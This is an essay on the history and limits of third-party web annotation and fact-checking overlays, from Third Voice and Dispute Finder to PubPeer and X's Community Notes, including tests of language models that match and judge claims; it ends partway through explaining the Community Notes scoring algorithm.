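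An operator could hire people to read everything. At Genius, according to Fleishman's follow-up post, *Web Annotation Addenda*, volunteers examined every annotation, and one full-time employee looked for anything they missed. Fleishman doubted that this could scale. Dissenter received about 4,000 comments a day. At 30 seconds each, that is 33 hours of reading, or four people working eight hours every day. Third Voice would have needed 5 million users for a page with 10,000 readers to average one note. If those users commented as often as Dissenter's, reading their comments would require about 200 people. A large company could afford this, but an overlay that earned as little as Third Voice could not.

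Thirty seconds is also too short to judge a correction. To decide whether the note about the bridge is right, a moderator has to find and read the auditor's report. A moderator who only wants to keep out abuse still has to look at the annotated page, because a sarcastic remark that suits a newspaper editorial may be cruel on a blog about an illness.

The page's owner is often the person best placed to judge comments on it, but an overlay excludes the owner by design. Dawson moderated her own blog, and so did many of the owners who objected to Sidewiki. Rye and colleagues found two administrators and no moderators among the 47,000 users who had commented on Dissenter, though they would have missed moderators who never posted. Gab had banned eight of these accounts, including one that had posted what looked like a federal official's home address and wished for an "accident".

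Moderators also rely on complaints, but the person a note attacks may never see it. Torba told CJR that Dissenter depended mainly on users to report illegal speech. Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar at Cornell, pointed out that nobody reports a violation if the people who see it don't mind it and those who would mind never see it. The Washington Post's employees would have had to install Gab's software to find the call for them to be hanged. Genius's report button had the same weakness, since only people who opened the annotated copy of a page would see the button.

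That left the browser stores as the only outside check on Dissenter. A store cannot delete a single comment, so Mozilla and Google had to either remove the whole extension, including any harmless comments, or leave it all in place.

### What did the remedies cost?

Voting was the usual remedy. On Third Voice, users voted posts up or down and could hide those below a certain score. Jason Lefkowitz, writing for online community managers in 1999, noted that this was the only moderation available. Search Engine Land reported that Google ranked Sidewiki entries by votes, abuse reports and what it knew about each author. As Golder warned, voting works poorly when few people take part. Votes also measure what the overlay's own users like, as the 27 likes for the hanging comment show, and an organised group can coordinate its votes.

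Of the remedies, Google's top entry did the least damage to the notes. The town could have used it to say that the $52 million included the approach roads, and readers would still have seen the auditor's figure underneath. But the town's account of its own mistake would have come first, and some readers would have treated it as settling the matter. An owner who was being harassed gained only a place to reply.

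Lefkowitz suggested telling owners when someone annotated their sites. Doug Schepers, who took part in W3C's annotation work, raised the idea again during the Genius dispute. In a message quoted by Young (2016), he wrote that the group had not worked out how to notify people, how to select notes, or whether sites could opt out. W3C approved its annotation standard less than a year later. A few of the people Hypothesis interviewed wanted a way to notify authors of annotations on their work, but the interviewees disagreed about authors' role in moderating them.

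Notifying page owners could make an overlay more useful as a check, because an owner who learns of a mistake can correct it for all readers, including those without the software. But someone like Dawson would get a message every time a stranger insulted her. Even Gawker agreed that flooding a writer with alerts about hostile notes would be abuse. Notifying only owners who ask for it would avoid most of this problem.

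An opt-out would protect people like Dawson and Watters much better. Assar proposed using robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells search engines which pages to skip. But the town could use the same file, and so could a publisher that filled its site with unchecked AI-generated articles. Owners with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to opt out. Genius went further, and by 2019, according to CJR, its tool worked only on sites whose owners had added a line of code. This stopped unwanted notes, but also most unwelcome corrections.

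Several of the people Hypothesis interviewed wanted to deny governments, newspapers and corporations any opt-out, and some wanted to leave out personal blogs unless the bloggers opted in. This seems the fairest division. An overlay would lose little by ignoring an online diary, although some personal blogs give medical advice to large audiences. But somebody has to sort the pages, and Larisa Mann, a researcher, said it was hard to write a policy or an algorithm for deciding who has power. Another proposal was to let annotators override an owner's refusal when a page was of public interest. Randi Lee Harper, who ran an organisation against online abuse, answered that this amounted to telling owners that their consent mattered, "but not really". The operator would also have to make moral decisions page by page, and enough human moderators would be hard to supply.

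Closed groups, which Third Voice offered, avoid the dispute almost entirely. A commenter on Binary Law suggested a variant in which each Sidewiki reader would see only notes by people they had chosen. Spammers and competitors would then have no audience, and few page owners would have grounds to complain about notes shared only within a class or a circle of friends. But a stranger who believes the town's figure for the bridge has no reason to choose the woman who read the auditor's report, so he would never see her correction.

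## Can software find disputed claims by itself?

Most of the overlays described so far tied each note to one page. Dispute Finder, a Firefox extension from Intel's research arm, was the first serious attempt to tie each note to a claim instead, no matter how a page worded that claim.

Rob Ennals, who developed the Dispute Finder browser extension, explained why in *Dispute Finder*, an October 2009 article in The Christian Science Monitor. He thought newspapers were disappearing, and many fact-checkers with them. *Highlighting Disputed Claims on the Web* (Ennals, Trushkowsky and Agosta, 2010) describes the design. The extension highlighted disputed sentences in red, and a reader who clicked on one saw a list of articles that supported the claim and a list of articles that opposed it. To dispute a claim, users had to link to an article from a reliable source and could not attach their own opinions,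 which left little room for the insults that had filled Third Voice.

Attaching notes to claims also eased the shortage of notes that had held back Third Voice. Dispute Finder imported its claims from fact-checking websites and placed the highlights itself, so it was somewhat useful even if only one person installed it.

### Four ways to mark a claim

Ennals and colleagues built four methods for deciding which sentences to highlight. They ranked the methods on precision and coverage but published no measurements of either.

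- In explicit page marking, a user selects a sentence on a page and marks it as disputed. She can read the sentence in context, so this method had the highest precision. It also had the poorest coverage, because each mark applies to one page. Users were hard to motivate when they doubted that anyone else with the extension would ever read that page.
- In bulk page marking, she types one wording of the claim, and a search engine returns snippets from hundreds of pages. She clicks on those that make the claim. This covers far more pages, but she sees each snippet out of context and might mark a sentence about the old bridge.
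- In server-side classification, her choices train a simple program that learns which short runs of words should or should not appear in a snippet. The program then marks further pages, including new ones. It covers more than any person could, with more mistakes.
- In client-side entailment, the extension compares every sentence on every page she opens with a copy of the claim database on her own computer. This had the most coverage and the worst precision.

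The released version checked entailment on the user's computer, so it could check a news article minutes after publication, as well as email and company intranets that no outside server could read. It also met Downes's objection to Third Voice, because the extension never had to send anyone the addresses of the pages its user visited. The database took up about 500 kilobytes. An experimental database with 1.1 million claims took up 50 megabytes, still small enough to download.

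### Margarine and butter

"Entailment" here means that a typical reader of the sentence would conclude that its author believes the claim, even if the author doesn't state it outright. One of the paper's examples is the claim "margarine is healthier than butter", which the extension looked for as follows.

1. It split the page into sentences.
2. It dropped very common words, such as "is" and "than", and stripped word endings, so that "reduces" and "reduced" would count as the same word.
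3. It did the same to the claim, which left three words: margarine, healthier and butter.
4. It highlighted any sentence that contained all three, in any order. If the claim had contained a negation, such as "not" or "never", the sentence would have needed one too.

The extension correctly highlighted "I prefer margarine to butter because it is healthier", which contains all three words. It missed "Butter is worse for you than margarine", which makes the same claim without the word "healthier", unless a user had entered that wording as a paraphrase. Each further wording needed its own entry. A claim that used "$40 million" would not have matched the forum post that complains about "forty million for that bridge".

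The rules also matched sentences that mean the opposite of the claim. "Butter is healthier than margarine" matched because it has the same three words. "Margarine is not healthier than butter" also matched, because the negation rule applied only when the claim contained a negation. The software could therefore have highlighted a doctor's rebuttal of the claim in red.

Ennals and colleagues knew of better algorithms, but theirs had to run inside a browser on every page without slowing it down. To save time, it first looked for the rarest word in each claim, judged by its frequency in Wikipedia, and skipped sentences that contained none of these words. On a computer of the time, the extension checked the New York Times front page in 50 milliseconds. It worked best on claims that people repeat almost word for word, such as famous quotations, and much worse on ideas that people phrase in different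 ways.

### What the testers found

The database held 2,609 claims. Of these, 1,457 came from Snopes, a site about urban legends, and 595 from PolitiFact, which checks American politicians. Many PolitiFact entries were exact quotations that nobody else would phrase the same way. The other 557 claims came from 140 of the 11,729 people who had installed the extension. About 2,300 people used the extension daily.

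The researchers wanted the database to include only claims that many people believed and that credible sources contradicted, because someone on the Web disputes almost everything. They left out the claim that the moon is made of cheese, since hardly anyone believes it.

The researchers tested successive versions of the tool on three groups of 12, 6 and 6 people, in sessions of about 45 minutes. They recruited the first two groups, who marked sentences by hand, through Craigslist. The third group came from their own laboratory and used the automatic matching. The researchers chose people who seemed likely to want the tool, and said the studies were meant to guide its design, not to validate it. The generally positive response is therefore weak evidence of demand, but the complaints are more informative because even people inclined to like the tool made them.

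Most users were frustrated by missing and mistaken highlights. Several visited a page they knew contained disputed claims and saw nothing marked. Others saw sentences highlighted in red that did not make the disputed claim. The small database and crude algorithm both contributed. When a page was unmarked, users couldn't tell whether it was sound, nobody had entered the claim, or the software had missed it.

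Few people could add claims well. Some pasted in the sentence in front of them and didn't see why the claim needed separate wording. One entered a claim about "Wood", meaning the guitarist Ronnie Wood, which the software could not tell from timber. Several couldn't decide how specific to be. For a page forecasting a temperature rise of a certain number of degrees by 2050, the claim could be that forecast or simply that temperatures will rise. A broad claim matches more pages but is harder to refute. One participant also said, "I want to see it work before I add stuff," but the software needed people to add claims before it could work.

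Some users took a red highlight to mean that the sentence was false, when it meant only that a credible source disagreed.

The researchers first showed each dispute as a diagram of arguments and counterarguments. People could read these diagrams but were bad at making them, and most cared more about who disagreed than why. For example, a regular reader of the New York Times would take a dispute seriously if the Times disagreed with the claim. So the researchers replaced the diagrams with plain lists of articles.

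### Whose disagreement counts?

If readers care mainly about who disagrees, whether a highlight has any effect depends on the sources behind it. Dispute Finder asked users to link only to pages that met Wikipedia's reliability standards, let them vote on the articles, and allowed moderators to delete links. But people tend to trust sources that share their views, so a conservative might dismiss an objection from a liberal newspaper. Showing him only sources he already trusted would strengthen the echo chamber that the tool was meant to weaken. Relying on widely respected sources would favour established opinion, even where dissenters were right. Users could also game the voting by promoting a feeble argument against a claim they supported in order to bury a strong one. Ennals and colleagues wrote that they had no good solution.

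SpinSpotter, a Seattle start-up that launched in September 2008, used written rules and a supervised crowd to find biased phrases in news stories. The journalist David Kaplan reported that it presented its founder as a conservative and its chief executive as a liberal. An advisory board of journalists from across the political spectrum set the rules. Readers installed a toolbar, selected a phrase they thought was biased, and chose the rule it broke. In a blog post, SpinSpotter (2008) explained that a "trust engine" calculated how much each user's marks should count. If users kept rating a phrase such as "third Bush term" as heavy spin, the software would mark it on other pages and ask readers to judge it there.

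The marking software needed many human marks to learn from. The company hired journalism students to supply them before the launch, but the students worked fewer hours than expected. When the company lowered the software's threshold to produce more marks, the marks were poor, and it launched without any automatic ones. On the linguistics blog Language Log, the post *Dumb mag buys grammar goof spin spot fraud* and its comments pointed out that one of the company's examples of the passive voice, "bombs land", is active. Mark Liberman, who tested the toolbar for the blog, found that two marks on a Business Week article vanished when he opened the printable version.

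SpinSpotter confirmed that each mark belonged to one page, because the software located it by its position in that page's code. So a news agency story that ran in ten newspapers had to be marked ten times. The site drew about 30,000 visitors in its first month and 7,000 in March 2009, when it closed. SpinSpotter's task was harder than Dispute Finder's, since whether a phrase is spin depends on the article around it, and no website lists which phrases are spin.

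A later project let readers choose their own sources. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh and Karger, 2024) describes Trustnet, an extension that lets users rate a page as accurate or inaccurate and give reasons. Users see ratings only from people they have chosen to trust or follow. A side panel turns green if all of those people who rated the page call it accurate, red if they all call it inaccurate, and orange if even one disagrees with the rest, which gives some protection against an echo chamber. The extension also puts symbols beside links, since people often read a headline without opening the article.

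The researchers recruited 32 people for two weeks and asked each to assess two items a day. They submitted 641 assessments, against 896 if everyone had done the full task, on subjects from politics to celebrity trials and nutrition. Much of this was material that professional fact-checkers rarely cover. But the ratings were attached to web addresses, so the old density problem returned. The researchers expected participants to come across so few ratings by chance that they asked them to visit a shared feed every day.

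Participants gave the tool an average of 2.57 out of 5 for how useful it would be if many people adopted it. Nine worried about abuse, such as coordinated attacks on an author, and eight about the time it took. The score may understate the tool's usefulness, because Trustnet is meant for friends and colleagues. The researchers failed to recruit the acquaintances participants had suggested and set everyone to follow everyone else, so participants were mostly judging a tool that showed them strangers' opinions.

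### How well do language models match claims?

In 2011 Dan Schultz, a student at MIT, was planning Truth Goggles, which would search news stories for claims PolitiFact had checked, an approach much like Dispute Finder's. In *Spinoculars re-spun?* (Language Log, 2011), Liberman expected a competent version to reach precision and recall between 0.6 and 0.8. This was an informed guess, made before the program existed, but it is useful to compare with later results.

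The best recent evidence on matching posts to claims that have already been checked comes from a contest, *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025). Competing teams received social media posts in ten languages and a large collection of claims that professionals had checked. For each post, a system had to return ten claims, and it succeeded if at least one was right. The best system succeeded for 96% of posts on average, and for 92% of the English ones, which it had to match against 145,000 claims. A standard method that ranks claims by the words they share with the post succeeded for 81% on average and 75% in English. When the post and the claim could be in different languages, the best system reached 86% and the word-based method 60%.

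One post in the collection argued in German that voters accept foreign rule by taking part in elections, and that a turnout below 50% would invalidate an "occupier statute." A system that finds disputed claims by itself has to match this post to the claim "Germany is an occupied country." Dispute Finder would have needed a paraphrase written specifically for that post to make the match.

However, every post in the contest had a matching fact-check, while most sentences on the Web have none. An overlay can't ask its user to choose among ten possible matches, so it also has to discard the wrong ones. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) describes a system in which a fast program finds the 50 most similar fact-checks for each post, and a language model then discards the irrelevant ones.

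The second step still involves the trade-off that Ennals and colleagues described. In tests reported in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), the model Mistral Large rejected 73% of the wrong fact-checks and 4% of the right ones. With a fuller description of the task and a few worked examples, it rejected 91% of the wrong ones but also 19% of the right ones.

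Suppose the first step finds ten candidates and one is right. On average, the model's two settings would leave the following:

| Instructions to the model | Right matches kept | Wrong matches kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.96 | 2.43 | 28% |
| Description and examples | 0.81 | 0.81 | 50% |

Precision of 50% would annoy readers as much as Dispute Finder did. Newer models do better. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), a small model, Qwen3 8B, rejected 75% of wrong candidates when it answered at once and 94% when it reasoned first. This figure means little without the share of correct matches the model also rejected, because a model can raise it by rejecting more of everything. Even at 94%, if the software gave the model one candidate for each sentence, a 50-sentence article containing no fact-checked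 claims could get three false highlights. The real number would probably be lower, because most sentences in an article don't resemble any fact-check.

Software now recognises a reworded version of a known claim far better than it could in 2010. Keeping precision high on ordinary pages, where known false claims are rare, is still harder, and the contest didn't test it.

### Checking a claim that nobody has checked

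Matching works only for claims already in the database. Jahanbakhsh and Karger noted this limit in Dispute Finder, since fact-checks often appear well after a false claim has spread. The limit is more serious for AI output. A matched note could in principle reach a chatbot's private answer, but if the chatbot invents a cost for the bridge in reply to one person's question, no fact-checker will have seen that figure.

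A language model can try to judge a new claim itself, and programs built on such models now draft Community Notes. Judging a claim correctly is harder than Dispute Finder's task, which was only to show that a credible source disagreed.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could assign PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", to more than 6,000 claims. Standard models working from memory had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Models that reasoned at length did little better, and web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's articles are on the Web.

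When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a searchable collection, the best score rose to 0.90. But the collection included the article about the claim being tested, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to find the right article and copy its answer. The result is good evidence of claim matching but little evidence of how well the models judge new claims. The low scores are also a poor guide to current ability, because the models date from early 2025 or before and six ratings are hard to tell apart. In an earlier study that used only true and false, the older GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy.

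Finding the evidence remains the weak step. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested the same systems on four collections of claims. The winner of a 2025 fact-checking contest placed 73% of the relevant documents in its top five results when it searched about 5,000 biomedical abstracts, but 10% when it searched 394,000 scientific abstracts for evidence on social media posts about climate. Supplying the correct evidence by hand raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across models. On the climate posts, programs that saw only the claim beat the contest systems, which suggests that the wording of those posts revealed the answer and that poor evidence can mislead a model. The contest limited entrants to modest hardware and open models, so stronger systems exist, but they also need the right document.

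*CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a program that checks spoken legal and clinical claims on the user's device, as Dispute Finder did with web pages. It searches a collection of reference texts and can answer that they do not cover a claim. On 141 test claims, it was correct 80% of the time. It made five serious errors, compared with 20 when the same model ran without the search. In its other 23 wrong answers, it declined to judge a claim that the texts covered.

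Negation caused much of the trouble, as it could in the margarine example. When the researchers asked the model for a verdict directly, it made 13 serious errors. In ten of them it called a true claim false, and most of those claims contained words such as "can't" or "only". Making the model restate the claim and quote the relevant rule before comparing the two cut the total to five, but it also refused to judge more often. The test covered only 141 claims, but true sentences marked false are the kind of error that readers of an overlay would notice first.

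Better models have not settled which sources to trust. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by the models with web search leaned strongly liberal, judged in part by which party's supporters had shared those sites on Twitter. Sharing measures a site's audience, not its accuracy, so the verdicts may still have been right. But a conservative reader who dismisses a correction because of who published it, the case that worried Ennals and colleagues in 2010, would have reason to dismiss many of these verdicts.

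## Where has third-party annotation lasted?

Third Voice and Sidewiki had too few notes on most pages to bring readers back, and Third Voice also ran out of ways to earn money. If that is why they failed, services that lasted should have found a way around these problems. Two that lasted are Hypothesis, which now mainly serves university courses, and PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published scientific papers. PubMed Commons, a rival to PubPeer, is a useful comparison because it closed despite its huge audience.

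### Hypothesis and the school year

Dan Whaley founded the non-profit Hypothesis in 2011 to put a public layer of review over the whole Web, as Third Voice had tried to do.

By March 2019 Hypothesis had 215,000 users and 5 million annotations. Hypothesis' *5 Million Annotations* (2019) reported that new annotations dipped in the spring and summer quarters, in line with the academic calendar. This is good evidence that students were writing many of the notes, since people who correct news articles or town websites have no reason to follow that calendar.

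In December of that year, Angell (2019) reported in *8 Million Hypothesis Annotations* that Hypothesis had more than 300,000 accounts. With about 4 billion people online, a page with 10,000 readers would have had fewer than one account holder among them on average, compared with 4 Third Voice users in 2001. Most accounts were also idle, since about 15,000 people were active in each of the two busiest months. Hypothesis therefore had proportionally fewer users across the Web than Third Voice, which had failed.

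Angell also published a breakdown of the annotations. Groups accounted for 61% and the public layer for 39%, but many notes in the public layer were private ones that only their author could read. The chart puts these at 28%, which could mean 28% of the public layer or 28% of all annotations. So between 11% and 28% of all annotations were public-layer notes that a stranger could read. (Some groups were open to outside readers too, which would raise the figure a little.)

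Hypothesis had meanwhile released an app for learning management systems, the software that universities use to run courses. Students at the University of Virginia open and annotate readings inside one of these systems, Canvas. They need no separate account, and the app can send their grades to the instructor's gradebook, according to the university's *Teaching with Social Annotation*. By December 2019, about 14,000 people had used the app to write 170,000 annotations in 550 classes. That was only 2% of all annotations on Hypothesis, so most students were probably still using ordinary groups. The app also gave Hypothesis a product that schools pay for.

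The total passed 80 million annotations by June 2025. *What We Learned from 80 Million Annotations (and Why It Matters)* (Santilli, 2025) describes them entirely as the work of students and instructors and does not mention a public layer. Santilli wrote that students take part more consistently when annotation is required but counts for little, and that they read more carefully when classmates will see their notes. She gave no figures for either point and was writing for a company blog aimed at schools, but both points fit the density arithmetic, because a teacher can require every reader of a text to annotate it.

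Some of this work resembles fact-checking. The University of Virginia suggests asking students to highlight a piece of evidence and judge whether it is convincing. But when a student marks an error in a chapter, only her class sees the note. Hypothesis lasted by finding a different use for notes, so its growth is not evidence that the public will correct the Web.

### PubMed Commons had the audience

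Most people in biomedical research use PubMed, the US government's index of papers in the field. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs it, began letting researchers comment on any paper in the index. Readers could reach the comments from the paper's PubMed entry without installing anything. Commenters had to sign their names and have published research themselves.

Few researchers commented on PubMed Commons. NIH reviewed the service in 2015, found little use, and kept it running in the hope that use would increase. By 2018, researchers had commented on only 6,000 of 28 million articles, or about one in 4,700, according to NCBI's *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018). NIH stopped accepting comments that February and took down the existing ones in March, though people could still download them.

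The density explanation does not cover this failure. Jefferson and Doshi (2018), in *RIP PubMed commons*, noted that PubMed had millions of users every day, all of whom could see the comments. Too few people were willing to write them. Mike Tatham, a University of Dundee researcher who had commented on two papers, replied to NIH's announcement that signing took "a certain degree of bravery", because the scientists he criticised might later review his papers and grant applications. He still thought that names and credentials had made the comments better. Another reader learned that the service existed only from the notice of its closure, so poor publicity probably contributed as well.

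A survey of machine-learning researchers gives some idea of how much signing deters people. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that at a 2013 conference that allowed only signed comments, 45% of respondents had commented happily, 15% had commented despite discomfort, and 40% had held back from commenting. If everyone who held back had written, the number of commenters would have risen by two thirds. An increase of that size would not have rescued PubMed Commons, but allowing unsigned comments could have increased its most useful comments by more, because a researcher who suspects a colleague of fraud has more to fear from signing than one who wants to praise a paper.

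### Who writes on PubPeer?

PubPeer opened in October 2012, a year before PubMed Commons, and lets people comment without giving their names. Each paper has its own page on the site, which anyone can read, and extensions for Firefox and Chrome link to that page from the paper's PubMed entry. Comments attach to the paper itself, so it doesn't matter which copy a reader has open.

PubPeer's anonymous founders wanted open discussion of research in general. *Concerns Raised Online Linger*, Yandell's article in The Scientist, reports that they were surprised at how many comments reported problems. Anonymity seems to have attracted accusations of misconduct in particular. In an early sample presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, 26 of the 29 comments about methods were signed, compared with only two of the seven that mentioned fabrication, falsification or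 plagiarism. The sample included comments that PubPeer had copied from PubMed Commons. Seven comments is a tiny number, but the pattern fits Tatham's account of the risk.

Jefferson and Doshi compared the 6,000 articles on PubMed Commons with about 54,000 comments on PubPeer. This comparison mixes articles with comments, and software wrote many of the PubPeer comments. In 2016, for example, a program called statcheck, which looks for statistical inconsistencies, posted its results on thousands of psychology papers. *Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review* (2023) excluded 47,633 publications that had only an automated comment, which left 51,882. That is at least 4,700 publications a year with a human comment, compared with about 1,400 a year for PubMed Commons, even though PubMed Commons was far more visible to readers.

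Even so, PubPeer covers very little of the literature. Its 51,882 publications would be less than 0.2% of the 28 million in PubMed, and PubPeer accepts papers from other fields too. It can work with such low coverage because its users look for bad papers and don't try to review every one. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports that by November 2026 people had posted more than half a million comments, and 20,784 papers had received a comment before they were retracted. That is about 35% of the 59,843 papers retracted since PubPeer opened. PubPeer users had also commented on 12,000 papers before those papers were corrected.

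The share is higher for highly cited papers. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop (blogging as deevybee, 2026) examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that publishers retracted between 2021 and 2025. She expected 10 to 20% of them to have comments made before the retraction, but found that 58% did. Ten prolific commenters had written the first comment on 27% of the 800, and the true figure may be higher because some people use a new pseudonym for each post.

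Neither percentage measures the share of all bad papers that have PubPeer comments, because a comment makes a retraction more likely and the sample excludes bad papers that nobody has noticed.

### Are the comments right?

PubPeer requires comments to contain only facts, logic and publicly verifiable information. It bans allegations of misconduct and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. The site does not check whether comments are scientifically correct. Bishop read 345 comments on papers from British universities and found that all of them followed the rules, but in some cases another commenter, sometimes the paper's author, had convincingly rebutted the complaint.

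Journals' decisions are a rough check on these comments. In *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) used keywords to sort 17,244 papers by the kind of comment they had received. About 64% had comments about manipulated images or data, and fewer than 1% had praise. Among papers accused of errors or misconduct, 21.5% had received a correction, a formal warning or a retraction. They estimated that this would reach 34% for papers published in 2019, once slower journals had responded.

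The other two thirds of complaints were not necessarily wrong. The Journal of Biological Chemistry had acted on 38% of the papers commenters had questioned, and Oncotarget on 13%. Commenters may have been somewhat less accurate about Oncotarget's papers, but differences between the editors probably explain more of the threefold gap. Journals are also slow when specialists have documented the problem. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found faulty images in 243 papers about brain haemorrhage. By July 2025 publishers had corrected 55 and retracted 19, or about 30%.

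Image problems suit this kind of checking because anyone can see from the paper alone that the same photograph appears twice under different labels. Comments that only disputed a paper's methods or interpretation led to a notice in 4% of cases. The correction to the town's bridge page is harder to verify than a duplicated photograph, but easier than an argument about methods.

### Why do journals respond at all?

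A PubPeer comment can work if it reaches one editor, whereas Third Voice's notes could affect only the people who saw them. Publicity seems to help. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) compared 274 papers whose problems had appeared on a public blog with 223 whose problems had stayed private. Journals corrected or retracted 23% of the public group and 3.1% of the private group. The groups were not randomized, and the private papers were slightly older, but both groups had about as many faulty images per paper and came from journals of similar standing. The known differences between the groups do not easily explain a sevenfold gap.

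PubPeer relies on editors to read its comments. The journals in the early Peer Review Congress sample were unaware of the PubPeer comments on their papers. Publishers now have a dashboard that shows them new comments, and Bishop estimates that an employee could check each day's posts in about 40 minutes. The median delay between a first comment and a retraction is still 10 months, during which most people who read the paper on the journal's site get no warning.

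PubPeer also alerts authors, who can reply on the paper's page. Dubois, Guaspare and Maddi, in *Post-Publication Critique as Public Accountability for Science*, collected 8,121 replies from 2013 to 2025. The replies ranged from denial and counter-attack to admission and constructive discussion.

### Complaints and lawsuits

Some authors have gone to court instead. Fazlul Sarkar, a scientist who said he lost a job offer because of PubPeer comments, sued the anonymous commenters. In 2015 a Michigan court ordered PubPeer to identify some of them. Retraction Watch's *PubPeer wins appeal of court ruling to unmask commenters* (2016) reports that three appeal judges reversed the order, ruling that the First Amendment protected the commenters' anonymity, though Sarkar could still pursue a defamation claim. If he had won, PubPeer would have lost the anonymity that was its main advantage over PubMed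 Commons. The American Civil Liberties Union represented PubPeer, but a small overlay could not count on such help.

Signing brought the risk that Tatham had described. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who looks for duplicated images, used her own name to question papers by Didier Raoult, a Marseille professor known for promoting hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19. In 2021 Raoult and a colleague, Éric Chabrière, filed a complaint against her and Boris Barbour, who helps run PubPeer. Their institute, IHU Méditerranée Infection (2022), counted at least 370 of its articles with PubPeer comments and called this harassment. It objected that many comments were anonymous and called some defamatory, such as an accusation of "neo-colonialist science".

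The ethics committee of France's national research organisation, COMETS (2021), responded that Bik had raised her questions with complete transparency. Chemistry World's *Integrity specialist has no case to answer over blackmail, extortion allegations* reported that prosecutors cleared her in 2024, after almost three years. The institute's complaint about the number of comments is weak, since an institute that publishes a great deal can have 370 papers with real problems. Its complaint about tone is stronger if PubPeer did let the neo-colonialism remark through, because that is hardly a publicly verifiable fact.

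Other critics worry more about the general mood than about fraud claims. In *An expert criticism on post-publication peer review platforms*, Sarigiannis (2026) complains of "hyper-skepticism" that aims to cast doubt instead of improving understanding, and asks for fairer rules. It is unknown how many authors agree. Researchers recently wrote to nearly 100,000 authors whose papers had received comments or who had cited such a paper, and fewer than 1% answered.

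### What do the survivors share?

Third-party annotation seems more likely to last when a group is already reading the same text, people have a reason to write notes, the subject is limited, and someone has the power to act on a note.

| System | Readers of the same text | Reason to write | Bounded subject | Someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis in courses | Yes | Coursework | Yes | No, beyond the class |
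| PubPeer | A few | Exposing bad research at low risk | Yes | Journals, universities |
| PubMed Commons | Yes | Weak, since signing was risky | Yes | Journals, universities |
| Third Voice, Sidewiki | Seldom | Weak | No | Page owner, who could ignore the note |

A general public annotation layer lacks all four on most pages. The town could correct its bridge figure, but it has no editor above it whom a note could embarrass, and the woman who read the auditor's report gains nothing by writing one.

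The conditions are not equally important. PubMed Commons met three of them but closed because it lacked the fourth, a reason for people to write. An annotation service can grow without anyone who can correct the text, as Hypothesis has, but it then does little to check the text's claims. On PubPeer, a note can have an effect with few readers if one of them is an editor.

The argument would be circular if we inferred that people had a reason to write from the fact that they wrote. Biologists' preprints, papers posted online before peer review, are a fairer test. Their readers share a subject, and their authors can post a revised version at any time, so only the reason to write is in doubt. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) reports that more than 90% of papers get no feedback under open commenting, and attributes this to the fact that a reviewer does all the work of a careful review while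 everybody shares the benefit. It proposes making reviews count on a researcher's CV and having editors ask people for them. PubPeer has tried a more direct reward, $1,000 for selected comments.

Comments on a few percent of preprints would be far better coverage than PubPeer's 0.2% of papers. PubPeer counts as a success and preprint commenting as a disappointment because they serve different purposes. A few determined people can find some of the worst papers, but vouching for every paper takes a reviewer for each one. Similarly, volunteers might expose some of a chatbot's worst published errors, though they can't vouch for all of its answers. The company that runs the chatbot could act on a single good complaint, as an editor can.

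Community Notes is the clearest counterexample to the list, because it has lasted without a bounded subject. Its volunteers write about anything posted on X. X itself has the power to show a note to everyone who sees the post, and the volunteers decide by vote when it does.

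## How does Community Notes choose which notes to show?

In Birdwatch, the Twitter pilot that became X's Community Notes, a note at first needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful. Outside researchers pointed out that organised groups could abuse this rule (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022).

If a site shows only notes that at least 84% of raters call Helpful, and ten people have rejected a bad note, its author needs 53 friends to rate it Helpful, because 53 of 63 is just over 84%. Hiding a good note takes far fewer people. If all 50 of a note's ratings are Helpful, ten rejections bring it down to 83%. Raising the threshold makes bad notes harder to publish but good ones easier to hide, and lowering it does the reverse. Even if nobody organises, the larger or more active camp on a site wins most of the votes.

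Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter replaced voting with a bridging algorithm, which shows a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

### From proposal to display

Suppose the town posts on X that its new bridge cost $40 million. Residents are split over the mayor, who championed the bridge. The woman who read the auditor's report wants to add a note saying the bridge cost $52 million.

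To become a contributor, a user needs at least six months' activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors start by rating other people's notes and have to earn the right to write their own. Users can also request a note on a post, and AI note writers work mainly from these requests.

At first only contributors see her note. They find it while browsing, in a feed called "Needs Your Help" or through a notification. They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can tick reasons, such as missing or unreliable sources. The note's status is Needs More Ratings until the algorithm decides otherwise. The formal minimum for a decision is five ratings, but *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective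 minimum for Helpful status at about ten.

According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X recalculates the scores about every hour, using some 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. When a note passes, X holds it back for 30 to 60 minutes while more ratings arrive, then shows it to everyone under the post. X can still stop showing the note until its status becomes permanent, two weeks after it was written.

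### What does the algorithm estimate?

The algorithm treats a Helpful rating as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

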